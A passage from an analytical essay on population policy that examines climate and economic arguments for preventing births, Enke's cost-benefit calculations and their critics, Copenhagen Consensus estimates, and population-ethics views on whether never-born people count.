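Births matter more if the world fails to cut emissions. In a worst case, where warming reaches about 6°C by 2200, Budolfson and colleagues find that the larger population adds 0.47°C. Kuruc, one of the team, gives "up to one-third of a degree" in a later essay. That is a real harm, but a government in that situation could prevent far more warming by cutting emissions per head. Pielke's *Take the Under* reports a larger effect, with projected warming in 2100 more than 0.6°C lower on some assumptions. But he slows the growth of both population and the economy, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of births.

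The Musk Foundation helped to pay for the study by Budolfson and colleagues, and Elon Musk campaigns for higher birth rates. Anyone can check the timing argument from the formula and a population's age structure, without trusting the researchers or their funder. Other parts of the study's case are less certain, especially the claim that a larger population will produce enough extra inventions to outweigh the added warming. Budolfson and colleagues also say that their result would not have held half a century ago or more, before emissions per head had begun to fall. So the climate argument for fewer births was strongest when governments were using force for other reasons, and it has weakened since.

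### From too many births to too few

Governments now worry more about falling births. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and its forecast for 2100 is 700 million lower than it was a decade earlier. The change is most striking in China, where projections of runaway growth made in 1979 and 1980 helped persuade the state to limit families to one child. Chinese women had 7.92 million babies in 2025, less than half as many as in 2016, and the population fell for the fourth year in a row.

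The state now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. In January 2026 it began charging 13% value-added tax on contraceptives, which had been exempt for about thirty years. Marriages still fell by about 7.5% in the first half of the year. In October the cabinet promised more help with housing, schooling and taxes to build a "fertility-friendly society", according to Reuters' *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026).

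The new fear of population decline also rests on forecasts. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the United Nations expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by 2100. A forecast for 75 years ahead deserves the same caution as the old warnings. Forecasters disagree even about the near future. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares three projections for 130 countries and territories, where women had an average of 1.98 children in 2023. The projections for 2038 range from 1.66 to 1.81. A state that forced women to have children because of the lowest projection would repeat the earlier mistake of basing coercion on an uncertain forecast.

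### A small chance of catastrophe

A defender of coercion can accept all of this and still argue that the forecasters might be right next time. If the disaster is large enough, even a small chance of it can dominate the expected value.

Suppose a government fears a famine that would kill 100 million people, and that forcing people to have fewer children now would halve the toll. The calculation also requires a moral judgement about how bad the coercion is, so suppose the government counts its harm as equal to 1 million deaths. If the chance of famine is 3%, coercion saves an expected 1.5 million lives (0.03 × 50 million), which outweighs the harm. But there is a 97% chance that no famine would have happened, in which case the government has harmed people without preventing any deaths. If the chance of famine is 1%, coercion saves an expected 500,000 lives, which does not outweigh the harm.

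The expected benefit of coercion therefore depends on the probability of famine, which nobody can measure directly, and confident experts can badly mislead a government. Suppose there are 1,000 similar situations, in 10 of which a famine is coming. Experts raise the alarm in 9 of those 10, but also in 297 of the other 990, so only 9 of the 306 alarms, or about 3%, are correct. If the experts said they were 90% certain and a government believed them, it would overstate the expected benefit by a factor of about 30.

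The government could also wait. Suppose that in ten years it will know whether the danger is real, but that using force then would save 30 million people instead of 50 million.

| Choice | Famine is coming (3%) | No famine (97%) | Expected net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force now | 49 million | −1 million | 500,000 |
| Wait, and use force only if the danger is real | 29 million | 0 | 870,000 |

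Waiting is the better choice, although using force now also passes the cost-benefit test if the only alternative is doing nothing. Using force now is better than waiting only if the chance of famine is above about 4.8%. If forecasters put that chance at 90%, waiting looks reckless, which is how overconfident forecasts lead governments to take drastic measures.

Waiting has value because some mistakes are permanent. A government that repeals a birth limit cannot give a child to a woman who has since become too old to have one, and sterilisation is often irreversible. A defender of force can reply that the effects of delay are permanent too, because children born in the meantime will have children of their own, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a century. This is a fair point, and it is why force saves fewer people in the example if it is used late. If late force saved fewer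 than about 18 million people, the government should use force at once. But the government can open clinics and schools while it waits, which reduces the danger, and little is lost if the alarm turns out to be false.

Ten years can also bring a lot of new information. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

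The argument is hardest to answer when the imagined disaster has no limit. If unchecked births might kill all 8.2 billion people, and force would halve the toll, then by the same arithmetic a chance of 1 in 4,100 would be enough to justify force. Past forecasts can't show whether the chance is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 400,000. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide everything, and they disagree about how to avoid it. But a government that counts the remote disasters force might prevent also has to count those it might cause. A smaller generation might lack the scientists who would have stopped a pandemic, and if that chance is also about 1 in 4,000, the calculation no longer supports force.

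## How did economists calculate the value of preventing a birth?

In the 1960s some economists argued that each extra child in a poor country makes everyone else slightly poorer, even if no famine or other disaster follows. A government that accepts this can compare what a birth costs other people with what it costs to prevent one, much as it would compare flood damage with the cost of a flood wall.

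The best-known calculation is by the American economist Stephen Enke, who published a first version in 1960 and a fuller one in *The Economic Aspects of Slowing Population Growth* (1966). According to Lam's *Perspective Paper on "Population Growth" for Copenhagen Consensus 2012* (2012), Enke's papers were reportedly behind President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 remark to the United Nations that less than $5 put into population control was worth $100 put into economic growth.

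### How Enke reached $263

Enke considered a country where yearly income is $100 a head and people save a tenth of it. He asked what a birth costs the people already alive there. For about 15 years, a child consumes food, clothes and other goods and produces almost nothing. If the birth doesn't happen, other people can have those goods. At a discount rate of 15%, Enke valued them at $280 at the time of birth. The figure is $384 at 10% and $212 at 20%.

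Between 15 and 55, a person produces more than he consumes, and other people lose that surplus if he is never born. Enke guessed that it came to no more than about $840 over the forty years. Because it arrives so late, it is worth only $17 at birth at a 15% discount rate. Preventing the birth is therefore worth $280 − $17, or $263, which is more than two and a half years of an average person's income.

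As a formula:

value of preventing a birth = Σ cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ − Σ sₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here cₜ is what the child would consume in year t, summed over years 1 to 15; sₜ is what the adult would produce beyond his own consumption in year t, summed over years 16 to 55; and r is the discount rate.

The $263 figure applies only if the birth would certainly have happened this year and preventing it leaves the chances of later births unchanged. Enke admitted that this was unrealistic, since most contraception postpones births. If a woman in her twenties has a 1 in 4 chance of giving birth in a given year, a year of contraception is worth about a quarter of that figure, or $65. A vasectomy is worth about $275 if the man's wife is 25 and $148 if she is 35. Enke treated such figures as the most a government should spend, and thought it could offer part of the money to couples as a bonus. He estimated that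 a programme relying mainly on intrauterine devices (IUDs) would cost about $5 per prevented birth, so the benefits seemed to be about fifty times the costs.

### A hundred times better than a factory

Enke also compared birth control with ordinary investment. Suppose a country of 5 million people produces $500 million a year. If its government invests $500,000 a year for ten years in factories that return 15%, annual output ends up $750,000, or 0.15%, higher. The same money would pay for contraception for 500,000 people a year at $1 each. Each person would otherwise have had an average of 0.15 births a year, so there would be 750,000 fewer births over the ten years, or 15% of the starting population. Since 15% is 100 times 0.15%, Enke concluded that birth control raises income per head about 100 times as effectively as investment.

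The ratio simplifies to

(f × y) / (c × r)

where f is the number of births each participant avoids per year, y is income per head, c is the yearly cost per participant and r is the return on investment. In the example it is (0.15 × 100) / (1 × 0.15), or 100. Enke tried other values of f and r and got ratios from 50 to 250.

He did not vary y, income per head, though the result depends heavily on it. In a country with an income of $1,000 a head and everything else the same, birth control would be 1,000 times as effective as investment. If contraception also cost ten times as much there, the ratio would fall back to 100. The calculation therefore gives much the same answer for Pakistan as for Switzerland, so it can't be evidence that Pakistan in particular has too many children.

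Zaidan (1968), in *The Foregone Benefits and Costs of a Prevented Birth*, ran into the same problem when he extended Enke's method for Egypt. He added further gains from fewer births, such as better-fed workers and higher savings, and admitted that the method had a built-in bias because the benefits always exceeded the costs. He thought this was right for overpopulated poor countries, but he was troubled that the method would also have shown large gains from birth control in the industrialising countries of the nineteenth century, whose economies grew very successfully without it.

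### Discounting and the adult's output

Critics have usually blamed the discount rate. In a 1975 review of the debate, *What Do Economists Really Know About Population?*, Livingstone called the $17 "rather suspicious". He also reported the economist Julian Simon's view that Enke's reasoning "immediately falls to the ground" at a low discount rate, because babies could then have a positive value.

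Enke gave no yearly figures, but simple assumed ones come close to his totals. A child who consumes $50 a year for 15 years costs $380 at a 10% discount rate, $292 at 15% and $234 at 20%. An adult surplus of $21 a year for 40 years matches his totals of $840 undiscounted and $17 discounted at 15%. The last column below repeats the calculation with a surplus of $50 a year instead of $21.

| Discount rate | Child's consumption | Adult's surplus at $21 a year | Value of preventing the birth | Same, with a surplus of $50 a year |
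|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $292 | $17 | $275 | $252 |
| 3% | $597 | $312 | $285 | −$145 |
| 0% | $750 | $840 | −$90 | −$1,250 |

On Enke's figures, preventing a birth is worth slightly more at a 3% discount rate than at 15%. A lower rate gives more weight to the surplus a person produces as an adult, but also to what they consume as a child. The value of preventing a birth becomes negative only when the rate falls below about 0.4%. Simon was therefore wrong to think that a low rate is enough to defeat the argument, because the adult must also produce more than Enke assumed.

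The surplus Enke assumed was low even by the figures for his own imaginary country, where 100 people produce $10,000 a year and consume $9,000. He wrote that as many as 40% of such a population could be under 15. Forty children at $50 each consume $2,000, so the other sixty people produce $10,000 and consume $7,000, a surplus of $50 each. With that surplus, preventing a birth benefits other people only at discount rates above about 4%, and at 3% it leaves them $145 worse off.

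Enke could reply that an extra worker adds less than the average worker, because land and machinery are shared among more people. This is a good reply in crowded countries where families already farm every field, and the true surplus there may be smaller than $21. Livingstone thought the reply was wrong for much of Africa in the 1970s, where farmers could still bring new land into use and an extra adult would produce about as much as the others. The value of preventing a birth then depends on how much spare land a country has, so a single figure for a "typical" poor country is nearly useless.

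At a 15% discount rate, though, what the adult produces barely affects the result. Enke defended that rate by saying that investment projects in poor countries earned 10 to 15%. Livingstone replied that Enke had confused the average return with the return on the next project. A poor country might have a limited number of very good projects, and once it had paid for those, more money might earn only 3%. Consumption also earns a return only if it is invested instead, and a family with one child fewer is likely to eat most of the food that child would have eaten. Enke himself thought that perhaps a third of the consumption freed by preventing a birth could be invested.

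### What the parents lose

A bigger fault is that Enke left out the people who want the child. Parents clearly lose something when a child they want is never born, though it is hard to say whether the never-born person does. The economist Harvey Leibenstein, one of Enke's main critics, compared the method to that of a farmer deciding how many cows to keep, who weighs what a cow eats against what it produces and keeps it if something is left over for him.

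Livingstone describes Leibenstein's example of a family that grows all its own food and has a third child. Five people share what four shared before, so the family's income per head falls by a fifth, and in Enke's terms the birth does harm. But nobody outside the family has lost anything, and the parents would rather have the child than the extra food.

Parents' spending gives some idea of how much they value children. Cain (1971), in *Issues in the Economics of a Population Policy for the United States*, estimated what a first child cost an American family at the time. Food, housing, schooling and other direct costs came to about $13,300, the mother's lost earnings to $11,500 and her extra work at home to $6,100, all valued at the time of birth. Parents who knowingly take on a cost of about $31,000 must think the child is worth at least that much to them. This inference holds only for planned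 births. Cain cites research finding that about 20% of American births, and 40% of those in poor families, were unwanted.

Counting the child's value to the parents can reverse Enke's result. Suppose that of the $280 a child consumes, the parents pay $230 and other people pay $50 through taxes. If the parents would have given up $300 to have the child, preventing the birth saves $280 but deprives them of something worth $300 to them. Society as a whole is $20 worse off, before counting the cost of enforcement. The argument for government action then rests on the $50 external cost, minus whatever the child would later contribute to other people, which is much less than $263.

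In 1970 Enke conceded that he should have included the money value of children to their parents. But Livingstone notes that Enke left it out of his later models too, and doubts that he saw how much difference it could make. Zaidan left it out on purpose, writing that in an overpopulated poor country one could "safely" assume that society should ignore parents' satisfaction. He gave no argument for this moral judgement.

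The omission matters much less when a programme is voluntary. Couples who ask for contraception are showing that they would rather not have a child now, so they lose nothing when the birth is prevented. There were many such couples. In surveys from eight countries, most parents with four children wanted no more. Livingstone accepted that Enke's calculation might be justified for a programme that only gave people information and prevented births they didn't want, but he did not think it could be extended to bonuses, strong persuasion or compulsion. Compulsion affects the couples who would have refused, and they have the most to lose.

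### The $5 birth

Enke's cost figure has the same weakness. He acknowledged that it assumed people would volunteer "without expensive propaganda campaigns". Livingstone cites a detailed estimate of $25 to $30 per prevented birth from Taichung, a city in Taiwan, where conditions were unusually favourable. Leibenstein reports that estimates from other programmes ran to more than $7,000. The devices were cheap, and nearly all the difference came from administration, publicity and persuading people. Many births were also delayed rather than prevented. In the countries for which Livingstone gives figures, an average of 55% of women fitted with an IUD were still using it two years later.

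Livingstone expected the cost of recruiting each couple to rise as a programme grew. Couples already looking for contraception cost almost nothing to recruit, those who are unsure cost more, and no ordinary campaign will reach the rest. Enke's 1974 model partly accounted for this by raising the cost of recruiting each woman from nothing when 15% of eligible women took part to $40 when half did. Most of the $40 was a bonus paid to the woman. Livingstone found the evidence for these numbers thin.

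A state that sterilises a couple who want another child, and pays them nothing, saves its treasury the rising cost of persuading people, but the couple bear the loss. An official who compares only budgets will therefore find force cheap.

### No births at all

If every birth lowers income per head, the best number of births by that measure is zero. Lam cites a 1962 reply to Enke by the economists Anne Krueger and Larry Sjaastad, who pointed out that by his standard every birth in every country is a mistake, even if the parents pay for everything. Simon similarly argued that income per head over the following 15 years would probably be highest if nobody had a baby in that time, but that the results would be "cataclysmic" some 25 to 30 years after he wrote.

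On Enke's own figures, consider a country where 40% of people would otherwise be under 15. After fifteen years without births, the same workers would share their output with 40% fewer people, so income per head would be two-thirds higher than it would have been. From then on, no new workers would arrive, and a shrinking labour force would have to support a growing number of old people.

Livingstone adds that Enke's calculation gives a couple's first child the same value as their seventh. The estimated return does not fall as births become rarer, so a government that followed the calculation strictly would put its whole investment budget into contraception.

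Enke did not recommend this. He wrote that birth control programmes could never usefully cost more than about a twenty-fifth of what governments spent on development, and that "in free societies" the state could go only as far as adults wanted fewer children. The second limit is sensible, but it does not come from his calculation. Only parents' refusal kept his argument from justifying the prevention of every birth, and a state willing to use force can override that refusal.

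His other reply was to build better models. These followed the whole economy for decades, so they counted the lost workers as well as the saved food. Enke reported that preventing births barely changed total output but left a smaller population with fewer dependants per worker, so income per head rose. The gains were large but not miraculous. Livingstone reports that after 30 years, income per head was 29% higher with falling fertility than with high fertility in a general model of Enke's, and 38 to 48% higher in Coale and Hoover's model of India. The modellers still did not count the value of children to their parents, and most of them said little about how a government would bring the birth rate down.

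Few of the critics thought birth control was a waste of money. Simon himself calculated, using Coale and Hoover's model, that preventing a birth was worth $114 at a 15% discount rate and $222 at 5%. Leibenstein accepted that family planning programmes had value but objected to the method for measuring it.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

Economists rarely cite Enke now, but they still calculate very high returns on preventing births. The best-known estimates come from the Copenhagen Consensus, a series of projects in which economists rank ways of spending aid by their benefit per dollar.

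In *Copenhagen Consensus 2012*, Kohler (2012) estimated the return on spending $3.6 billion a year to provide contraception to the 215 million women in developing countries who wanted to avoid pregnancy but used no modern method. He relied on estimates that the programme would prevent the deaths of 640,000 newborns and 150,000 mothers, and valued preventing these deaths at 30 to 50 times the cost, depending on how he counted and priced the years of life saved. The Copenhagen Consensus Center adds about $60 per dollar spent for faster growth in income per head, and reports a total of $90 to $150 per dollar.

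Kohler used discount rates of 3% and 5%, so these ratios, unlike Enke's $17, don't depend on a 15% rate. He said he would not count the welfare of people who are never born, because economists have not agreed on how to do it. He reported that programmes in the 1980s had spent between $45 and $260 per averted birth in 2010 dollars. Enke's $5 would be about $34 in 2010 dollars.

In the most carefully studied programme, in the Matlab area of Bangladesh, fieldworkers visited every married woman of childbearing age at home every two weeks. Averting a birth cost about 120% of a year's income per head. Enke valued a prevented birth at about 260% of a year's income, so at Matlab's cost the benefits would have been roughly twice the costs, not fifty times. The programme did work. Women in the villages it served had about one fewer child, and their children were 25% less likely to die before the age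 of five.

Lam, whom the Center asked to review the paper, was "quite skeptical" of the ratios. He doubted that supplying more contraceptives would reach most of the 215 million women. When surveyors asked such women why they used no contraception, 12% in Kenya and 22% in Nigeria mentioned cost, access or not knowing about it. More cited health worries, religion, infrequent sex or opposition from themselves or their husbands. In an experiment in Zambia, vouchers for quick, free contraception reduced unwanted births when women received them in private, but not when couples received them together. Colombia's large national programme accounted for only 6 to 7% of the fall in fertility there, and fertility fell about as fast in Brazil, which had almost no organised programme.

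Lam also doubted the benefits. Couples regularly have children knowing that it will lower the family's income per head, so he saw no reason for governments to make income per head their goal. He also objected to counting the public money saved on schools and clinics. Leasure's earlier *Some Economic Benefits of Birth Prevention* counted only what a birth costs taxpayers over 25 years. Lam argued that this approach leaves out the taxes the child will later pay, and that many parents would have paid for the schooling themselves if they had to. Kohler reported savings on schools and clinics but warned that they could mislead, because parents with fewer children may want more schooling for each.

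Lam still thought that many African countries needed better family planning services, but he objected that the ratios were no basis for choosing these services over schools or malaria control. Kohler reports on his own web page that the project's expert panel did not rank family planning highly either.

The ratio still rose in the next round, when Kohler and Behrman, in *Post-2015 Consensus*, set yearly benefits of $432 billion against the same $3.6 billion cost, a return of $120 per dollar. Canning (2014), in *Benefits and Costs of the Population and Demography Targets*, raised the question Kohler had set aside. Economists call a change an improvement if everyone is better off, and Canning asked whether "everyone" includes the children who would exist in one case but not the other. He thought the problem was probably insoluble and should make economists humble about the whole exercise.

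Canning's more practical complaint was that people like having children, so assuming a child is worth nothing to its parents "cannot be right." To show that income per head is a poor measure of welfare, he imagined a law forcing every adult to work 80 hours a week, which might double incomes without making people much happier. Cutting the population by 1% through fewer births raises income per head by about 1% in the short run, since children don't work. Canning observed that, by this measure, China's one-child policy was a great success and a zero-child policy would be even better. Simon had raised the same objection 45 years earlier, and Kohler and Behrman had not answered it.

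Canning added that if couples have roughly the number of children they want, the last child is worth only slightly more to them than it costs. Preventing that birth therefore makes little difference to their welfare. The same reasoning suggests that strict limits do much more harm than mild ones. A couple who want three children but are allowed only one lose the second as well as the third, and they probably value the second more.

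He did accept the health benefits, which he thought could justify ratios of up to 50 to 1. Contraception lets women avoid the births that are most dangerous for mother and child, which are those when the mother is very young or too soon after her last birth. A programme can deliver that benefit without reducing the number of children anyone has. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Population and Demographics* also mentions the objection of Michael Herrmann, an economist at UNFPA, that the method can't account for human rights.

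The latest estimate is much closer to Canning's position. *Achieving Maternal and Neonatal Mortality Development Goals Effectively* (Madise, Nandi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a package of family planning and better emergency care at birth in 55 poorer countries would cost $3.2 billion a year and return about $87 per dollar. Of the $281 billion in yearly benefits, $238 billion comes from saving newborns and $16 billion from saving mothers. Only $25 billion comes from the higher incomes that follow lower fertility, and without it the return would still be about $80 per dollar.

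The newborns' lives account for most of the total because Madise and colleagues valued each year of life at $2,983. Saving a baby from death in the first month therefore counts as a gain of about $200,000. In Enke's country the birth of the same baby would have counted as a loss of $263, because he included only what the child would add to or take from other people.

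## Does a person who is never born count?

Enke could have defended leaving out the child's own welfare by saying that someone who never exists has lost nothing. That defence is one of the main points of dispute in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist.

With the missing term added, the calculation becomes

value of preventing a birth = E − P − w × W

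E is the external cost of the birth, minus anything the child would later contribute to other people. P is what the parents lose by not having the child, W is the child's lifetime welfare, and w is the weight an analyst gives to that welfare. Any harm that force itself does to the parents is additional to P.

### One birth, four answers

Suppose a birth would cost other people $30,000, the parents would lose $10,000 if they didn't have the child, and the child's life would be worth $100,000 to the person living it. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare, including that of additional people. The child's welfare therefore gets a weight of 1, and preventing the birth is worth 30,000 − 10,000 − 100,000, or −$80,000. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The child's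 welfare therefore gets a weight of 0, and preventing the birth is worth 30,000 − 10,000, or $20,000. In this example, preventing the birth has a net benefit only if the weight is below 0.2.

On other views, the child's life counts only for the amount by which its welfare exceeds a standard. On the average view, that standard is the average welfare of everyone else, so a birth is good if it raises the average. On a critical-level view, it is a fixed level of welfare, which the analyst has to choose.

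| View | What the child's life counts for | Value of preventing the birth |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $100,000 | −$80,000 |
| Person-affecting | $0 | $20,000 |
| Average, where others average $150,000 | −$50,000 | $70,000 |
| Average, where others average $60,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 |
| Critical level of $50,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Critical level of $90,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

On the last two views the sign changes when the standard is $80,000. (The average view also divides the result by the size of the population, which doesn't affect the sign.)

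The total view may appeal to opponents of birth limits, but it can also count voluntary contraception as a loss. If the parents don't want the child, they gain $10,000 from avoiding the birth instead of losing that amount, yet on the total view preventing the birth is still a loss of $60,000. A government that accepted this could argue for forcing the couple to have the child, provided the force did less than $60,000 of harm.

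### The trouble with counting everyone

The standard objection to the total view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1,000 billion. Two thousand billion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have twice that total, so the total view ranks their world as better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

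It is difficult to avoid the conclusion that a person who is never born counts. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears, 2022) starts from the modest claim that adding a person with a good life, without affecting anyone else, can't make the world worse. A world with an extra child at a welfare of 50 is therefore at least as good as a world without her. If the same child has a welfare of 100, the world is better than if she has 50, and so better than the world without her. If every good life adds value in this way, enough small additions can outweigh almost anything.

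Spears and Budolfson have also argued that every plausible way of adding up welfare leads to some version of the repugnant conclusion. According to an essay in The Economist, they and 27 other scholars stated in 2021 that this implication alone is not enough to reject a theory. If they are right, the repugnant conclusion is no more an objection to the total view than to its rivals. But answering that objection gives no positive reason to think that a government owes anything to people it could bring into existence.

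A critical level avoids Parfit's version, because lives barely worth living fall below it and count as losses. But some good lives also fall below it. With a level of $90,000, a child whose life is worth $80,000 to her makes the world $10,000 worse, though she is glad to be alive. A life of torment worth −$1 million makes it $1,090,000 worse. Creating 110 of the contented children therefore counts as worse than creating one tormented child. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has raised an objection of this kind.

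The average view now has few defenders. Parfit imagined a world containing only Adam and Eve, both very happy, and then added a quadrillion people who were almost as happy. Average welfare falls, so on the average view the world has become worse. The view also makes the value of a baby today depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age, since their welfare is part of the average. In a rich country, it would favour preventing the births of children who would be happy but less well off than most, usually the children of the poor.

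Kuruc and colleagues argue that the choice between these views matters less for real policies than for invented cases. In their simple model, welfare per person rises every year while the population shrinks. The total and average views both favour slowing the decline, because more people would then live in the better, later years. This agreement assumes that extra people don't lower living standards. If they do, the two views can disagree, and defenders of birth limits think extra people do lower living standards in the situation they face.

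### Is it neutral to add a happy person?

Most people who support fewer births probably hold something like the person-affecting view. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed it in 1973, writing that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He saw nothing wrong with a couple deciding to have no children, even if the children would have flourished, because nobody would exist to suffer the loss.

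According to *Cost‐benefit analysis and population* (Broome, 2000), analysts have traditionally ignored changes in population because they think such changes are neither benefits nor costs. John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, found this idea attractive and tried hard to save it before giving it up.

In *Repugnant Interventions*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a short version of the argument that adding a person is not neutral. She compares a world without a certain child, a world where the child has a welfare of 5, and a world where the child has a welfare of 100. Nobody else is affected. If adding the child is neutral, both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the world without, and so exactly as good as each other. But the world where the child has a welfare of 100 is clearly better than the one where it is 5.

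The person-affecting view also fails as a way of ranking policies if analysts compare two policies only by their effects on people who exist under both. Kuruc and colleagues show this with an example like the following, where the numbers are lifetime welfare.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 10 | never exists |
| Policy 2 | 9 | never exists | 9 |
| Policy 3 | never exists | 11 | 0 |

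Only Ann exists under both policies 1 and 2, and she prefers policy 1. Only Cara exists under both 2 and 3, and she prefers policy 2. Only Ben exists under both 3 and 1, and he prefers policy 3. A government that followed these preferences would switch from policy 1 to 3, from 3 to 2, and from 2 back to 1.

Defenders of neutrality can say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without her, because the two are not fully comparable. A world where the child's life is at 5 and a world where it is at 100 can then both be incomparable with the world without her, although the second is better than the first. This answers Broome's argument, but the incomparability extends further than defenders might like. If improving the child's life from 5 to 100 doesn't settle the comparison, a moderate loss to other people may not settle it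 either. In the earlier example, an analyst could no longer say that the birth makes the world worse, even though it would cost the parents and other people a net $20,000.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel out real harms. Rabinowicz (2009) defends it in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* and regards the greediness as acceptable. The dispute makes little difference to the case for coercion. If neutrality means that the two worlds are equally good, it is inconsistent. If it means that they are incomparable, there is no longer a $20,000 gain to justify preventing the birth, and only much larger external costs would give a clear answer.

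A defender of birth limits could argue from duty instead of from which worlds are better. On this view, a government owes nothing to people who will never exist, but it must answer to those who do, and they can complain about crowded schools. Broome's argument doesn't refute this view. But a woman the state sterilises also exists, and her complaint is much stronger than one about crowded schools. Once complaints matter, a favourable total of costs and benefits is not enough to answer her.

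It is also unclear how many people share the intuition. Spears reported a survey in which nearly three-quarters of participants saw a reason to create a person just because that person's life would be happy. Aaron (2022) argues in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors make the survey unreliable.

### Future people who owe their existence to the policy

Forecasts of overpopulation are mostly about people who are not yet alive, which raises another difficulty because a government's policy affects who will be born. A child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and so be a different child. Any large policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit thought that after one or two centuries, nobody alive would have been born if the government had chosen a different policy.

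Suppose a government leaves birth rates alone, and in 150 years the country is crowded and poor, though life there is still worth living. The government's choice didn't make the people living there worse off, because under a birth limit they would never have existed, so it seems to have harmed none of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it undermines the claim that births will harm other people, at least when those people live far in the future.

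Few philosophers conclude that governments may leave future people in misery. Most think that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a woman with a temporary vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines, and if she waits, she will have a different child without them. It seems better to wait, although waiting doesn't help the child who would have had migraines.

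Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. This principle is plausible, but it doesn't apply to birth limits, which are meant to change that number. Anyone who defends coercion for the sake of distant generations therefore needs a broader theory that counts people whose existence depends on the policy. It is then hard to explain why the children whose births the policy prevents should count for nothing. An average view or a high critical level would explain this, but with the drawbacks already described.

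The problem is much smaller for harms in the next decade or two, because most of the people who would suffer them are already alive. Enke's savings on food and clothing were of this kind.

### Deaths of children who were never conceived

Health researchers face the same problem when they evaluate contraception. In 2014 a group coordinated by the World Health Organization and a partner body estimated that spending about $5 more per person each year on the health of women and children in 74 countries would prevent 147 million child deaths by 2035. *How not to count the health benefits of family planning* (Zionts and Millum, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021) points out that family planning would prevent 78 million of these deaths, mostly because the children would never exist.

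They found the same method in a 2016 study from the Disease Control Priorities Network, a research project that the Gates Foundation funded. Its researchers estimated that meeting 90% of the unmet need for contraception would prevent almost 28 million births a year. They counted 913,000 fewer deaths of newborns and older children among the benefits. But about 27 million of the children never born would have survived, and the researchers assigned no value to their lives.

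In the formula, this gives full weight to the lives that would end early and no weight to the others. Every birth carries some risk of an early death, so this method gives every birth a negative expected value. Zionts and Millum call the method "functionally antinatalist", meaning that it treats creating people as always bad on balance, though they doubt that the researchers intended this. It would also count curing infertility as harmful, since some of the resulting babies would die early.

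Campbell (2025) works through a similar case in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*. Health researchers often count any death before an ideal age of 86.6 as a loss of healthy years. Suppose that curing a couple's infertility is worth 5 healthy years to them, and that their child lives to 80. The child's death counts as a loss of 6.6 years, so the cure counts as a net loss of 1.6 years, even though the couple had the child they wanted and the child had a long life.

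Zionts and Millum don't say how much a potential life should count, but they ask researchers either to count all the lives that a programme prevents, long and short, or to leave out the deaths of children who are never conceived. Kohler's figure of 640,000 newborn deaths prevented by contraception, which accounted for much of his return, raises the same question.

The best defence of the older method is that contraception spares some parents the grief of losing a baby. This is a real benefit to people who exist, but researchers should then count the grief rather than a lifetime of lost years. Zionts and Millum also accept that children who survive because births are better spaced count as lives saved.

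Some researchers already separate preventing a death from preventing a birth. *The cost of inaction to strengthen the resilience of primary health care*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, left deaths resulting from additional pregnancies out of its main analysis "to avoid circular logic". GiveWell (2025), which recommends charities, counts the children saved by better-timed births but gives no weight, positive or negative, to lives that contraception prevents.

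That second choice is now the main point of dispute. GiveWell calculated that if a potential life had even 20% of the value of an existing one, family planning programmes would do more harm than good in its model. A commenter on a post by MSI Reproductive Choices, a family planning charity, objected that giving potential lives zero weight is an extreme answer to an uncertain question, and that an intermediate weight would be more usual. Another replied that counting potential lives could make economic development look bad, because richer countries have fewer births. The first commenter answered that development could have this drawback and still be good overall. GiveWell's *Family Planning Mobile Outreach* (2026) keeps the weight at zero and lists this among the ways its estimate could be wrong.

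Greaves thinks the inconsistency is more fundamental. She describes a couple who would have six children, three of whom would die in infancy. A programme to save children would let all six grow up. A family planning programme alone would leave the couple with three children, two of whom survive. With both programmes, they have three children and all three survive. The same number would reach adulthood with no programme at all, so the only difference is that the three children who would have died in infancy are never born. Greaves doubts that the usual grounds, saving lives and slowing population growth, can make this a top priority for donors.

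Her example leaves out what the parents gain. The mother has three pregnancies instead of six and buries no children, which is a large benefit to her if she chose it. *Taking Exception. Reduced mortality leads to population growth* similarly supports child survival and voluntary family planning, partly because people have a right to determine their own lives.

Many of the GiveWell staff and donors who were comfortable giving zero weight to a child who is never born cited respect for reproductive autonomy. Defenders of a voluntary programme can give this reason, but a state that forces women to have fewer children can't, because it overrides the choice that justified leaving the potential child out.

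### Removing suffering by preventing the sufferers

Some philosophers would count potential people, but only their suffering. David Benatar defends this view in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), starting from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody misses it |

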